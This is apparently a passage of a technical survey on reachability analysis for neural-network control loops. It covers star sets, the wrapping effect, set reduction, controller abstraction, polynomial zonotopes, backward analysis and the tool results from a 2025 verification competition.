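A long update time is easier to cover in short segments of length δ. For linear equations or linear inclusions, Chen and Sankaranarayanan give the rule

Ωᵢ = e^(Aδ)Ωᵢ₋₁ ⊕ V,

where Ωᵢ covers the times from iδ to (i + 1)δ. The matrix e^(Aδ) moves the whole segment forward by δ, and ⊕ is the Minkowski sum with a set V that covers the uncertain inputs. For star sets, this is an affine map followed by the addition of new variables. NNV has separate settings for the two durations. One is the time between controller actions, and the other is the step for solving the plant's equations.

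With a fixed update time τ, the next control step starts from the set at τ. The analysis needs the flowpipe only for the safety check and can then discard it, along with the extra variables from its convex hull. If the update can occur at any time between l and h, the safety check must cover all times from 0 to h. The flowpipe over [l, h] becomes the next set of states, so its extra variables stay. This set is still sound, but it contains states that some runs never reach, because the analysis applies every old command until h, even for runs that received a new one earlier.

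The segments also tighten the error bounds in a loop with an anytime sensor. Suppose the update time is between 0.1 and 0.3 s, and the error function is P(τ) = 0.1/τ. If the analysis treats these times as one interval, it must use an error bound of 1 m for all of them. With two segments, it still needs 1 m for the states from 0.1 to 0.2 s, but only 0.5 m for those from 0.2 to 0.3 s. It must then pass two star sets to the controller, and each can split again later.

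A tool's proof holds between samples only if the tool covers that time. The competition's pendulum problem also has a discrete-time version, which checks the angle only at steps 10 to 20 and moves the state forward by the *Euler method*, adding the current rate of change times 0.05 s. A proof for that version does not cover the angle between steps, and it applies to the differential equation only with a bound on the Euler method's error.

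Whether a controller meets its requirement can also depend on its timing. Another tool in the competition, immrax, can only analyse controllers that act continuously. With the same pendulum network acting continuously, a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set failed to reach the required range within 0.5 s. Four other tools proved that the network meets the requirement when it holds each command for 0.05 s. An anytime loop changes its update time as it runs, so a proof for one fixed update time doesn't apply to it.

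### One pendulum step with sensor error

Suppose the pendulum's angle and angular velocity are both between −0.5 and 0.5, so θ = 0.5α₁ and ω = 0.5α₂. The sensor returns θ̂ = θ + e₁ and ω̂ = ω + e₂, with errors of at most 0.05. The controller's neurons are all stable over these readings, and the torque is T = −1.5θ̂ − 0.5ω̂. The controller holds this torque for 0.1 s. By the Euler method, the next state is

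θ′ = θ + 0.1ω and ω′ = ω + 0.2 sin θ + 0.8T.

The equation for θ′ is linear, so the new angle is 0.5α₁ + 0.05α₂, which ranges over ±0.55. In the equation for ω′, the sine becomes θ + r with |r| ≤ 0.060. If the analysis preserves the relation between state and torque, it can substitute the readings into T and collect terms:

ω′ = −θ + 0.6ω − 1.2e₁ − 0.4e₂ + 0.2r.

The largest possible value is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.012 = 0.892. Gravity pushes a leaning pendulum further over and the torque pushes it back, and their terms add up to a coefficient of −1 for θ.

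If the analysis stores the torques separately, it knows only that T is between −1.1 and 1.1. The new velocity is then

ω′ = ω + 0.2θ + 0.2r + 0.8T,

and its largest value is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.012 + 0.88 = 1.492. This value requires the pendulum to lean as far as possible in one direction while the motor pushes as hard as possible in the same direction, which this controller never does.

| Method | Angle θ′ | Velocity ω′ | Area of the set | Variables |
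|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact image | ±0.55 | ±0.884 | 0.88 | – |
| Linearisation, torque linked to state | ±0.55 | ±0.892 | 0.90 | 5 |
| Linearisation, torque stored separately | ±0.55 | ±1.492 | 2.94 | 4 |

The starting set has an area of 1. It shrinks, as it should, when the analysis keeps the relation. Dropping the relation saves only one variable and almost triples the area in one step. The linearisation itself adds only 0.008 to the largest velocity, and using parallel lines for the sine would remove that increase.

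Losing the relation also loosens the error bounds on later linearisations. After a second step, the angle ranges over ±0.54 with the relation and ±0.70 without it, which raises the Lagrange bound for the third step from 0.075 to 0.157.

These sets describe the Euler model. To cover the real pendulum, the analysis must account for how the velocity and the gravity term change during the 0.1 s. With the torque linked to the state, the angular acceleration stays below 8.1 rad/s², so the true angle differs from the Euler result by at most 0.041 rad. The true velocity differs by at most 0.008 rad/s. Adding a box that covers both differences makes the set sound for the differential equation. The angle correction is large compared with the linearisation error, but most of it is linear in the state and the torque. Solving the linearised differential equation exactly, instead of using the Euler method,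 would remove that part without a box. Between samples, the angle stays within about 0.01 rad of the straight line between its first and last values.

Shorter update times reduce all of these errors except the sensor's. In this step, sensor error adds 0.1 × (12 + 4) × 0.05 = 0.08 to the largest velocity. If the sensor's error function is P(τ) = 0.005/τ, halving the update time doubles the error bound from 0.05 to 0.1, so the contribution per step is still 0.08. The linearisation remainder's contribution halves from 0.012 to 0.006. With twice as many steps, sensor error adds twice as much per second, and the remainder adds the same as before.

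## Limiting the growth of star sets over many steps

With triangles, a fixed sensor error and only ten unstable neurons per step, the braking car's star set would still grow from two predicate variables to 362 in 30 steps, and each linear program would have to include all the variables accumulated by then. When a network takes images as input, the star set can grow this much in a single pass. In the method from *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), one ReLU layer can add a variable and three constraints for every pixel.

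Exact splitting instead increases the number of star sets. If each one splits into three at every step, a single star set becomes 59,049 after ten steps. Convex hulls, which loops with varying update times may need, roughly double the number of variables at each step. A long analysis has to limit both the number of sets and the number of variables, and most ways of doing so reduce precision.

### Boxes and the wrapping effect

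The simplest reduction replaces the star set with its interval hull at the end of a step. For an n-dimensional state, this takes 2n linear programs and leaves n variables and 2n constraints, however large the original set was. But the hull can include unreachable states, which the analysis carries into the next step, where the next hull adds more. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) describes this *wrapping effect* as over-approximating over-approximations.

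A mass on a frictionless spring shows how quickly the excess compounds. In suitable units, its position and velocity rotate around the origin. Suppose each step rotates them by 45° and the starting states fill the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates.

| Step | True area | Area with one hull, at this step only | Area with a hull at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
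| 3 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1,024 |

A single hull at most doubles the area, but taking a hull at every 45° step doubles it each time. After eight steps, every state is back where it started, but the computed set is 16 times too wide. Shorter steps make this worse. With 40 steps of 9°, the set is 218 times too wide. Damping stops this growth only if it is strong enough. If the controller shrinks the true set by 10% per 45° step, the hulls still widen by 27% per step.

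In the 2019 braking study, taking the interval hull at every step added almost no error over 45 steps, so the size of this error depends on how the loop mixes its coordinates.

A tilted box often fits better. The analysis chooses n independent linear combinations of the coordinates, finds the range of each with two linear programs, and keeps all states within those ranges. For the spring, combinations that turn with the state remove the loss entirely. For the cars that braked for one second, with d = 72 + α₁ − α₂ and v = 20 + α₂, a good choice is d + v and v, because d + v is simply 92 + α₁. If a disturbance then shifts the distance and speed by up to 0.5 each, the options compare as follows:

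| Set | Area | Variables | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star set | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Tilted box, bounds on d + v and v | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Interval hull, bounds on d and v | 15 | 2 | 4 |

In an anytime loop, the box must also include the update time as a coordinate, because the next sensor error depends on it. In the earlier example of cars starting between 40 and 60 m away, τ varies by ±0.1 s, but τ − 0.0125d′ varies by only ±0.015 s. A tilted box that bounds this combination preserves most of the link between distance and sensor accuracy, which an interval hull loses.

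### Removing variables and constraints one at a time

Dropping a constraint is always sound because it never removes points from the set. If the constraint is redundant, the set doesn't change. One linear program can check for redundancy by maximising the constraint's left side subject to all the other constraints.

Variables are harder to remove because each one contributes αⱼvⱼ to the state. The analysis can bound the unwanted variables with linear programs and enclose their combined contribution in a box, which needs only n new variables. If a constraint involves both removed and remaining variables, the analysis replaces the removed terms with their smallest possible value, which loosens the constraint.

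Old sensor errors are good candidates for removal in a loop that contracts. In the earlier plant with x′ = 0.5x − 0.5e and errors of up to 0.1, each error changes the state by at most 0.05 at first and by less than 0.0001 ten steps later. Removing the outputs of unstable neurons is riskier because their constraints link the command to the reading. For the toy controller, replacing y with a free variable between 0 and 2 loses as much precision as storing speeds and commands separately.

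Reduction methods for constrained zonotopes also apply to bounded star sets after conversion. One method solves an equation for one variable and substitutes the result everywhere else. This removes one variable and one equation, but discards the requirement that the variable lie between −1 and 1. Raghuraman and Koeln give a test for when discarding this requirement leaves the set unchanged. For example, if the equation is ξ₁ = 0.5ξ₂ + 0.3ξ₃, the bounds on ξ₂ and ξ₃ already keep ξ₁ between −0.8 and 0.8.

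When the test fails, the set grows. For example, the cars within 71 m form a triangle of area 0.5, described by α₁ − α₂ + 0.5s = −1.5. Eliminating α₁ leaves a rectangle with distances from 70 to 71 m and speeds from 19 to 21 m/s. Its area is 2, twice that of the interval hull. If the analysis first tightens the range of α₂ from [−1, 1] to its true range, [0, 1], the same elimination gives the interval hull.

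*Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (2019) describes a procedure that rescales the variables between eliminations. For each equation, it estimates how much eliminating each possible variable would enlarge the set, then eliminates the one with the smallest estimate. The work per equation grows with the cube of the total number of variables and equations, so the procedure is slow if it is put off until the set has many of them. A separate procedure removes variables without removing equations, but it can't reduce the number of variables below the number of coordinates plus the number of equations.

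Raghuraman and Koeln also reduce sets by *inner* approximation, which gives a smaller set inside the original. Such a set may leave out reachable states, so it can't be used to prove safety.

### Merging star sets

After exact splitting, the analysis can merge the resulting star sets into their convex hull, which is more precise than using triangles instead of splitting. For every linear quantity, the hull has the same maximum and minimum as the original sets, so merging the toy controller's two pieces still gives the exact range of next speeds, which the triangle overestimates. Computing the pieces takes time, however, and the hull adds variables. An interval hull of all the pieces, as in the approximate braking analysis, needs fewer variables.

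Merging star sets can make a proof fail when the unsafe set lies between them. Suppose a controller can steer a car around either side of an obstacle 1 m wide. In one star set, the car is 1 to 2 m left of the obstacle's centre, and in the other it is 1 to 2 m right. Any convex set containing both also contains the obstacle, so the analysis returns "uncertain" even if it computes the convex hull exactly.

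An analysis can check whether a merged set touches W and keep the pieces separate if it does. Even if it doesn't, unreachable states between the pieces may enter W a few steps later, so the analysis should store the unmerged sets in case it needs to undo the merge. It also makes sense to merge pieces that lie close together and receive similar commands, since they leave little room for unreachable states between them.

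### Splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting set creates more star sets, but each covers a smaller region and has fewer unstable neurons. The benefit depends on where the set is cut. The toy neuron's input is 0.5 − α₁ + 0.5α₂, and its triangle has an area of 1. Cutting at α₁ = 0 makes the neuron stable in one half and reduces the triangle's area to 0.5 in the other. Cutting at α₂ = 0 leaves the neuron unstable in both halves, with triangle areas of 0.75 and 0.5.

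Uniform cuts are wasteful because precision loss is rarely uniform. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, decide during the computation when and where to split. They use boxes, which they call partitions, and treat each one as follows:

1. Move the box forward for a fraction of the control period and measure how much its width has changed.
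2. Use this rate to predict the width at the end of the period.
3. If the prediction exceeds a chosen limit, return to the start of the period and halve the box in every coordinate, which gives 2ⁿ boxes. Otherwise, finish the period.

Computing bounds on the neural network usually takes the most time, so one depth limit controls how many times a box can be split, and a second controls how deep in the splitting the smaller boxes still get new network bounds. Beyond the second limit, the smaller boxes reuse the bounds of the larger box they came from.

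On a linear plant with two state variables, the method gave a smaller final set than its competitors in less time:

| Method | Time | Area of final set |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided splitting | 0.83 s | 0.0075 |
| Uniform splitting, same box method | 1.47 s | 0.0090 |
| ReachLP, uniform splitting | 3.15 s | 0.010 |
| ReachLP, splitting guided by simulations | 2.16 s | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB, branch and bound | 3.68 s | 0.012 |

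Harapanahalli and colleagues report a 33% gain in accuracy over ReachLP's uniform splitting, in a quarter of the time. The 33% is how much larger ReachLP's set is, which makes the new set 25% smaller. The gain was more modest for a nonlinear vehicle with four state variables, where each split produces 16 boxes. In the more precise of two settings, the time fell from 4.3 to 3.3 s and the volume by 2%.

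Their error bound, derived for a controller that acts continuously, also divides the excess width into parts from the starting box, the network bounds and the disturbances. If the loop expands at rate c, the first part grows like e^(ct) times the starting width. Splitting reduces this part and new network bounds reduce the second, but splitting can't reduce the third because the disturbances are the same for every box.

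Sensor error acts like a disturbance here. If x′ = 0.5x − 0.5e and the sensor error e is at most 0.1 in either direction, a starting range of width 1 becomes a range of width 0.6 after one step. Dividing the starting range into 100 equal parts gives 100 ranges of width 0.105, of which sensor error contributes 0.1. These ranges overlap heavily, and their union still has width 0.6.

### Encoding several steps at once

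The wrapping effect comes from rebuilding the set at every step. A *one-step* (or concrete) computation uses only the set from the previous step. A *multi-step* (or symbolic) computation treats several passes through the controller and plant as one function and bounds its output directly. For the spring, eight steps of 45° combine into a full turn, which leaves the square unchanged. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) describes the same choice for computations that run backwards from a target set.

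A multi-step computation with star sets keeps the predicate variables from one step to the next, which preserves the relations between the current state, the starting state and past sensor errors. Replacing a star set with its interval hull discards these relations.

How fast the computation grows with the number of steps depends on the encoding. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) uses mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, to represent which piece of each function applies. If one step has m such variables, n steps have nm, and a solver may have to examine about 2ⁿᵐ cases. With m = 10, that is about a thousand cases for one step and a billion for three. Typical problems are much easier than this worst case.

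Sidrane and Tumova therefore choose the number of steps automatically. Their algorithm computes the set one step ahead, then two, and so on, always from the initial set. When it estimates that a longer computation would exceed the time budget, it covers the remaining steps in jumps of the longest length that fit the budget. On pendulum, car and oscillator examples, it matched the error of hand-tuned schedules in 20–70% less time. However, a short jump from a tight set can give a tighter result than a long jump from a loose one.

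Rober and How instead spend the extra time only where safety is in doubt. Their method, CARV, computes sets one step at a time until one touches an unsafe region. It then recomputes that set directly from one several steps earlier, preferably one it has already refined. If the new set still touches the unsafe region, CARV goes back to the start and recomputes the sets in a chain of long jumps. It doesn't refine a loose set that is far from any obstacle, since that set can still be shown to be safe.

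| Method | Two-state plant, 30 steps | Ground robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the starting set | 21 s | 540 s |
| All steps at once | 29 s | out of memory |
| Fixed schedule of jumps | 1.8 s, no proof | 9.7 s, no proof |
| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

The robot has only three state variables, but the proof by splitting needed 648 cells, or 33,696 set computations over 52 steps, and used all 32 GB of memory. Rober and How found the cell sizes by trial and error. They used boxes throughout, but the same strategy would suit star sets. The analysis would take an interval hull after every step and, if a hull touches W, return to an earlier hull and keep the variables from there on.

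A small controller makes much longer encodings possible. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* bounds 100 steps at once for controllers with two hidden layers of eight neurons each. This took 101 s for a simple wheeled vehicle and 2,153 s for a drone with 12 state variables, whose starting set was divided into four parts. The method uses linear bounds, which avoid the exponential cost of examining every combination of active neurons. But encoding 100 steps requires 100 copies of the controller, with 200 hidden layers in total, and each layer can loosen the bounds. With a network of three hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the computed set grew without limit although the simulated paths stayed bounded.

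### Analysing a smaller controller

If the controller is too large, the analysis can use a smaller network instead and add a bound on the difference between their outputs. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Shao (2023) feed the same input to both networks, subtract their outputs in an extra layer, and compute the largest possible difference ρ. The combined network is larger than the original, but the analysis needs to compute ρ only once if the input set covers everything the controller will receive.

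In a test on a nonlinear adaptive cruise control loop, a network with two layers of five neurons replaced a controller with five layers of 20 neurons, with ρ = 1.0234. This reduced the computation time for 300 control steps, or 3 s of driving, from 12.4 s to 1.1 s. In a star-set analysis with triangle relaxations, the smaller network would add at most ten variables per step for its neurons and one for the difference between the two networks, compared with at most 100 for the original controller.

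Xiang and Shao enlarge the set of commands by ρ/2 in each direction, but their definition of ρ requires enlarging it by the full ρ. For example, if the original network always returns 1 and the small one always returns 0, then ρ is 1, and enlarging {0} by 0.5 gives [−0.5, 0.5], which does not contain the true output. In the cruise control test, a constant error of ρ would shift the car by about 3.3 m in 3 s, compared with 1.7 m for half that error. The gap between the cars starts more than 30 m above the required distance, so the proof would probably still have succeeded with the full ρ.

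In an anytime loop, the difference between the small network and the original also affects the update time. If the small network returns τ = 0.1 s and the original may differ by 0.05 s, the analysis must allow for τ = 0.05 s. With P(τ) = 0.1/τ, this doubles the sensor error bound from 1 to 2 m.

Another approach merges neurons in the controller. Lal and Prabhakar, in *Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replace each group of neurons with one neuron whose weights are intervals covering all the original weights. The resulting *interval network* represents infinitely many ordinary networks. To analyse it with star sets, they build one network from the lower ends of the intervals and another from the upper ends, compute the output set of each, and take the convex hull of the two.

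Merging neurons quickly makes the intervals too wide. If two neurons both output 1 and have outgoing weights of 1 and −1, their contributions cancel. After merging, the weight can be anything from −1 to 1 and is doubled because the merged neuron replaces two, so the contribution ranges from −2 to 2. Later layers multiply this excess width. On four ACAS Xu networks, merging neurons in groups of eight took about 1.2 s per network but gave output limits between 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵. Merging in pairs took 4 to 6 s and brought the limits below 10¹², the bound to be proved.

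In a control loop whose network has three layers of 100 neurons, reducing each layer to seven neurons cut the time per step from 14 s to 1.5 s in an eight-step run. But one state variable's upper limit rose from about 3 to almost 10²¹. The plant step may cause some of this growth because it uses a Minkowski sum of states and commands, which loses the relation between them.

The seven-neuron version is also unsound. After two steps, its range for that variable starts at 6, so it does not contain the original network's range of 2.64 to 2.84, as an over-approximation must. The lower and upper networks can cause such an error. Suppose the input is 1 and there are six hidden neurons, the first three with input weights 1, 1 and 2 and the last three with 1, 2 and 2. The output is 3 plus the first three neurons minus the last three, or 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. Merging each group of three gives two neurons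 with weights between 1 and 2. The lower network returns 3 + 3 − 3 = 3, and the upper network returns 3 + 6 − 6 = 3. Their convex hull is the single point 3, which excludes the correct output of 2.

*Interval star sets* avoid this error. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar, in *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, allow intervals in the centre and basis vectors and use interval arithmetic for the affine maps. In the example, this gives an output range of 0 to 6, which is wide but contains 2. They describe their half-space cut as exact, but it can also leave extra states. For example, a cut at 0.5 does not change an interval star set with centre [0, 1] and no predicate variables, because the cut restricts only predicate variables. The method is still sound, and they report that it is faster than an earlier method based on mixed-integer programs and handles larger interval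 networks.

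## Other set representations for nonlinear loops and how they compare

Star sets suit ReLU networks, but a nonlinear plant maps sets to shapes that star sets can enclose but not represent exactly. Other representations drop the constraints, the linearity or the convexity, and each keeps different information from one step to the next.

### Polynomials over a box

A *Taylor model* is the set of all points p(z) + r, where p is a polynomial, z is in a fixed box, and r is in a small box I. The polynomial lets it represent curved sets. But because z can take any value in its box, there is no simple way to intersect a Taylor model with a half-space, as there is with a star set.

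Taylor models are mainly a way to solve differential equations. Suppose ẋ = −x and the state starts at x₀ = 1 + 0.1z, with z between −1 and 1. *Picard iteration* inserts a guess for the path into the equation and integrates. Starting from the constant x₀, two rounds give the polynomial x₀(1 − t + t²/2). To bound its error over a step of 0.1, the solver guesses a remainder of at most 0.00021 and integrates once more with this remainder included. The new remainder is at most 0.000204, which is within the guessed bound, so the bound is valid.

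The result is a polynomial in both the starting state and the elapsed time t. That would be useful when update times vary, because the analysis could replace t with the expression for τ. A star set has no variable for time, so the product of update time and velocity needs the separate enclosure described earlier.

JuliaReach, a tool in the 2025 competition report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. Before each pass through the network, the Taylor model's linear terms can become the zonotope's basis vectors, and a box encloses the remaining terms. The zonotope then encloses each unstable ReLU in a parallelogram with twice the area of the triangle that a star set uses.

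*Polynomial zonotopes*, which CORA uses for both the network and the plant, avoid this change of format. They have the form

c + Σ(product of powers of the α's)·gᵢ + Σβⱼhⱼ,

where every α and β ranges from −1 to 1. The first sum preserves polynomial relations between coordinates, and the second is an ordinary zonotope that absorbs errors. For the cars between 40 and 60 m whose update time depends on distance, the exact image is

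(d′, v′) = (40, 17.5) + α₁(8, −0.5) + α₂(−1, 2) + α₁α₂(−0.2, 0).

This is already a polynomial zonotope, so it needs no box for the product term. Its bounds are harder to compute, though, because adding the extremes of each term gives distances from 30.8 to 49.2 m, while the true minimum is 31.2 m. The linked star set gave the same range, so the polynomial form only helps if later steps use the exact shape.

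Polynomials can also fit a ReLU closely. For inputs between −1 and 1, the parabola 0.5x² + 0.5x + 1/16 stays within 1/16 of max(0, x). The strip around it has an area of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the triangle and 1 for the parallelogram. But using a parabola at every layer doubles the degree, so five layers would give degree 32. The analysis has to keep moving high-order terms into the independent part, which loses the relations they carried.

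### Choosing a better polynomial

Most tools that replace a nonlinear function with a polynomial use a Taylor expansion, which fits best at the centre of the set. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead fits a Chebyshev polynomial over the whole range. It keeps the rest of the computation, including the polynomial zonotopes, the same, so any difference in the results comes from the choice of polynomial.

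For the sigmoid on the range −4 to 4, the largest errors are:

| Degree | Taylor | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1, so the Taylor enclosure is useless here, and higher degrees make it worse. The sigmoid becomes infinite at ±πi in the complex plane, so its Taylor series at zero converges only for inputs closer to zero than π. Making the sigmoid ten times steeper makes this range ten times narrower. Steep sigmoids often blend two control modes, so the range is narrowest where the controller switches modes. Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, although wider ranges need higher degrees.

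Xie and Alanwar also identify cases where their method offers little or no benefit. If the plant's equations are polynomials, neither expansion is needed, and 280 paired runs on two oscillators gave identical results. For sines, cosines and exponentials, Chebyshev polynomials widen the range that a given degree can certify by at most a factor of two, so they help little with the pendulum's own equation. They also help little with the error function c/τ, which becomes infinite at τ = 0, on the real axis. In that case, the two expansions perform about equally well at low degrees.

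In closed loops, changing only the polynomial moved some requirements from "unknown" to "proven". These proofs cover a discrete-time map and apply to a continuous plant only once the discretisation error is included.

### Linear bounds on a graphics processor

The number of terms in a polynomial grows quickly with the number of state variables. DiffReach, the tool from *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, therefore restricts its Taylor models to the form c + Az plus a box, with an optional term for products of time and state. Without that term, the set is a zonotope with a fixed number of basis vectors. Representing the set for an n-dimensional state takes about n² numbers, however many steps the analysis runs, and a graphics processor can handle many such sets at once.

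DiffReach bounds the network's output with CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, and makes the lower and upper bounds share a slope so that the output has the same form as the input. It also treats c + Az as an extra first layer, which preserves the relation between coordinates. CROWN-Reach, another competition tool, also combines Taylor models with CROWN. According to the DiffReach paper, such tools typically reduce the Taylor model to intervals before calling CROWN. But Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe CROWN-Reach as combining the Taylor models symbolically with the linear bounds, which should preserve at least part of the relation.

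The largest DiffReach example has 72 state variables, for six drones that pull on each other like masses on springs. The tool computed 100 steps of 0.02 s in about 0.2 s, while simulating 100,000 random starts took 2.2 s. On average, the tool's position ranges were 1.37 times as wide as the simulated ones. It overestimates the true ranges by less than this, because sampling misses the extremes.

Results were worse for other plants. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed horizontal range of the hand was 0.84, against 0.48 from sampling. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced the computed range only to 0.74. A fixed-size representation keeps memory use from growing, but the sets themselves can still grow. In longer runs with a single drone, 42% of the continuous-time computations gave sets of infinite size, and splitting lowered this to 24%.

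### Intervals that move as one trajectory

The tool immrax began with the smallest representation, a box with one lower and one upper bound per coordinate. It builds an *embedding system*, a set of differential equations for these 2n bounds, where n is the number of coordinates. The lower bound on a coordinate changes at the lowest rate that any state on that side of the box could have, and the upper bound at the highest rate on its side. For the pendulum, where θ̇ = ω, the lower bound on the angle θ changes at the lowest angular velocity ω in the box. These rates are easy to compute with *mixed monotonicity*, which splits each equation into parts that increase and parts that decrease with each variable. One simulation of the embedding system then encloses every trajectory of the original system.

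Propagating boxes is extremely fast but loses every relation between coordinates. In the DiffReach developers' comparison on a drone, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach but returned sets of infinite size in up to 95% of cases. A newer immrax method propagates polytopes in constraint form instead. The contraction-guided splitting described earlier is another way to limit the excess width of boxes.

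### Choices stored as whole numbers

Exact splitting turns one star set into many. A *hybrid zonotope* stores all of them in one object by adding binary variables to a constrained zonotope. Each unstable ReLU needs one binary variable to record whether it is on or off. With b binary variables, the object can represent up to 2ᵇ convex pieces. It can also contain gaps, so it can represent a car passing an obstacle on either side without including positions inside the obstacle.

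The accuracy for a nonlinear plant can be improved by enclosing sin θ with more straight pieces. Two binary variables can select one of four pieces, so after k steps a hybrid zonotope needs 2k binary variables for the sine, while star sets would need 4ᵏ separate stars. The safety check is then the hard part, because a solver may have to examine all 4ᵏ combinations.

A mixed-integer program can represent the same choices without ever constructing the set. Akinwande and colleagues, who introduced the polyhedral enclosures described earlier, encode a ReLU with input x between l and u as

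y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz and y ≤ x − l(1 − z), where z is 0 or 1.

These constraints force y = 0 when z = 0 and y = x when z = 1, so they encode the ReLU exactly. Relaxing them to let z take any value from 0 to 1 makes the permitted pairs (x, y) form exactly the triangle that star sets use.

For the plant, a polyhedral enclosure bounds each nonlinear function from below and above at selected points. It joins neighbouring points into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and encloses the function over each one. Further integer variables select the triangle. The solver then minimises and maximises each of the n coordinates of the next state, which takes 2n mixed-integer programs and gives a box. The program can also encode several steps together, with the drawback described earlier.

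### Working backwards from the goal

Every method so far starts from the initial states. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers the last few steps by working backwards from the unsafe set or the goal.

With disturbances, a target has two backward sets, one of states that may reach it and one of states that are certain to. Suppose x′ = 0.5x + ε, with ε between −0.05 and 0.05, and the target is x′ ≤ 1. A state may reach the target if x ≤ 2.1, but it is certain to reach it only if x ≤ 1.9. To prove that the loop avoids an unsafe set, the analysis must include every state that may reach that set, so it over-approximates the backward set. Proving that the loop reaches a goal requires states that are certain to get there, so the analysis uses an *inner* set, one that lies inside the true backward set.

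The over-approximation starts with the whole operating region. Mixed-integer programs find the smallest and largest values each coordinate can take if the next state is to lie in the target. These bounds form a smaller box, over which the nonlinear functions are easier to enclose, so the method repeats the calculation until the box stops shrinking. Everett and colleagues devised this refinement for linear plants, and FaBRIC extends it to nonlinear ones. For a rotating body with six state variables, its box was over 2,900 times smaller than the one from an earlier method and took less time to compute.

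The most successful variant for the inner set tests sample points and keeps those whose computed next states all lie in the target. It then fits a large box inside the convex hull of these points and checks the whole box with a forward computation. The samples are used only to choose the box, so the guarantee comes from the final check.

FaBRIC combines its forward and backward analyses. To prove avoidance, the forward sets must not intersect the unsafe set, and the last forward set must also not intersect any backward set. To prove reaching, the last forward set must lie inside the inner set. On a unicycle model with 50 steps, 47 of them forward, the two proofs together took between 521 and 793 s, depending on the network. Forward analysis alone took between 1,158 and 2,928 s to prove both properties. Replacing the last three forward steps with backward ones saved more than half the time,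 so those three steps apparently took up most of the forward analysis.

The gain doesn't hold for every system. On a small oscillating cart, the combined method took about 17 to 26 s instead of 2 to 3 s, and on the rotating body it took about twice as long as forward analysis alone.

Star sets could provide the forward half of such a proof. Checking that a star set lies inside a box takes 2n linear programs, and checking that it does not intersect a box takes one.

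### The 2025 competition

The report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues covers 12 problems and five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. The plants have two to 12 state variables. The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

The table gives the time, in seconds, that each tool needed to settle each case. A dash means the tool reached no conclusion for the full starting set or reported no result. In rows marked "unsafe", settling the case means proving that a violation occurs.

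| Case | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 27 |
| Oscillating cart, ReLU network | 4 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 232 | 25 |
| Oscillating cart, tanh output | 4 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 64 |
| Oscillating cart, sigmoid network | 4 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 118 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.1 | 10 | 16 | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 11 | 99 |
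| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | – | 67 | 2,399 | – |
| Double pendulum, second controller (unsafe) | 4 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Airplane (unsafe) | 12 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 36 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | – |
| Drone | 12 | 30 | 3,485 | – | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 423 | 129 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.0 | 21 | 5.2 | 405 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | – | – | – |
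| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | – | – | – |

CROWN-Reach settled 13 of these 15 cases, CORA 12, JuliaReach 11 and NNV 7. The remaining problem, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, runs in discrete time and switches between nine networks. CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV gave the same answers on all eight of its cases, three safe and five unsafe. JuliaReach attempted four of them, and its answers matched the others.

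NNV was the weakest of the four tools on the nonlinear problems, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute its unresolved cases to over-approximation. The comparison with CORA is the most informative because both tools run in MATLAB and NNV uses CORA for nonlinear plants. On the seven cases both resolved, NNV took 2.6 to 204 times as long as CORA. The plant solver can't explain most of that difference. More likely causes are the conversion between star sets and zonotopes and the many small starting sets NNV needs to compensate for that conversion.

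On the oscillating cart, each tool did best on the kind of network its set representation fits. With the ReLU network, NNV, which uses star sets, took 25 s, and the report mentions no split of the starting set. JuliaReach took 232 s and had to split the starting set into 240 boxes, because its zonotopes enclosed the network too loosely. With the other two networks, JuliaReach needed no split and finished in under half a second, while NNV divided the starting set into 768 and 384 parts.

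How a controller was trained affected verification as much as the choice of tool. The navigation problem had two controllers, one trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA took 423 s for the first and 2 s for the second, and JuliaReach and NNV could verify only the second.

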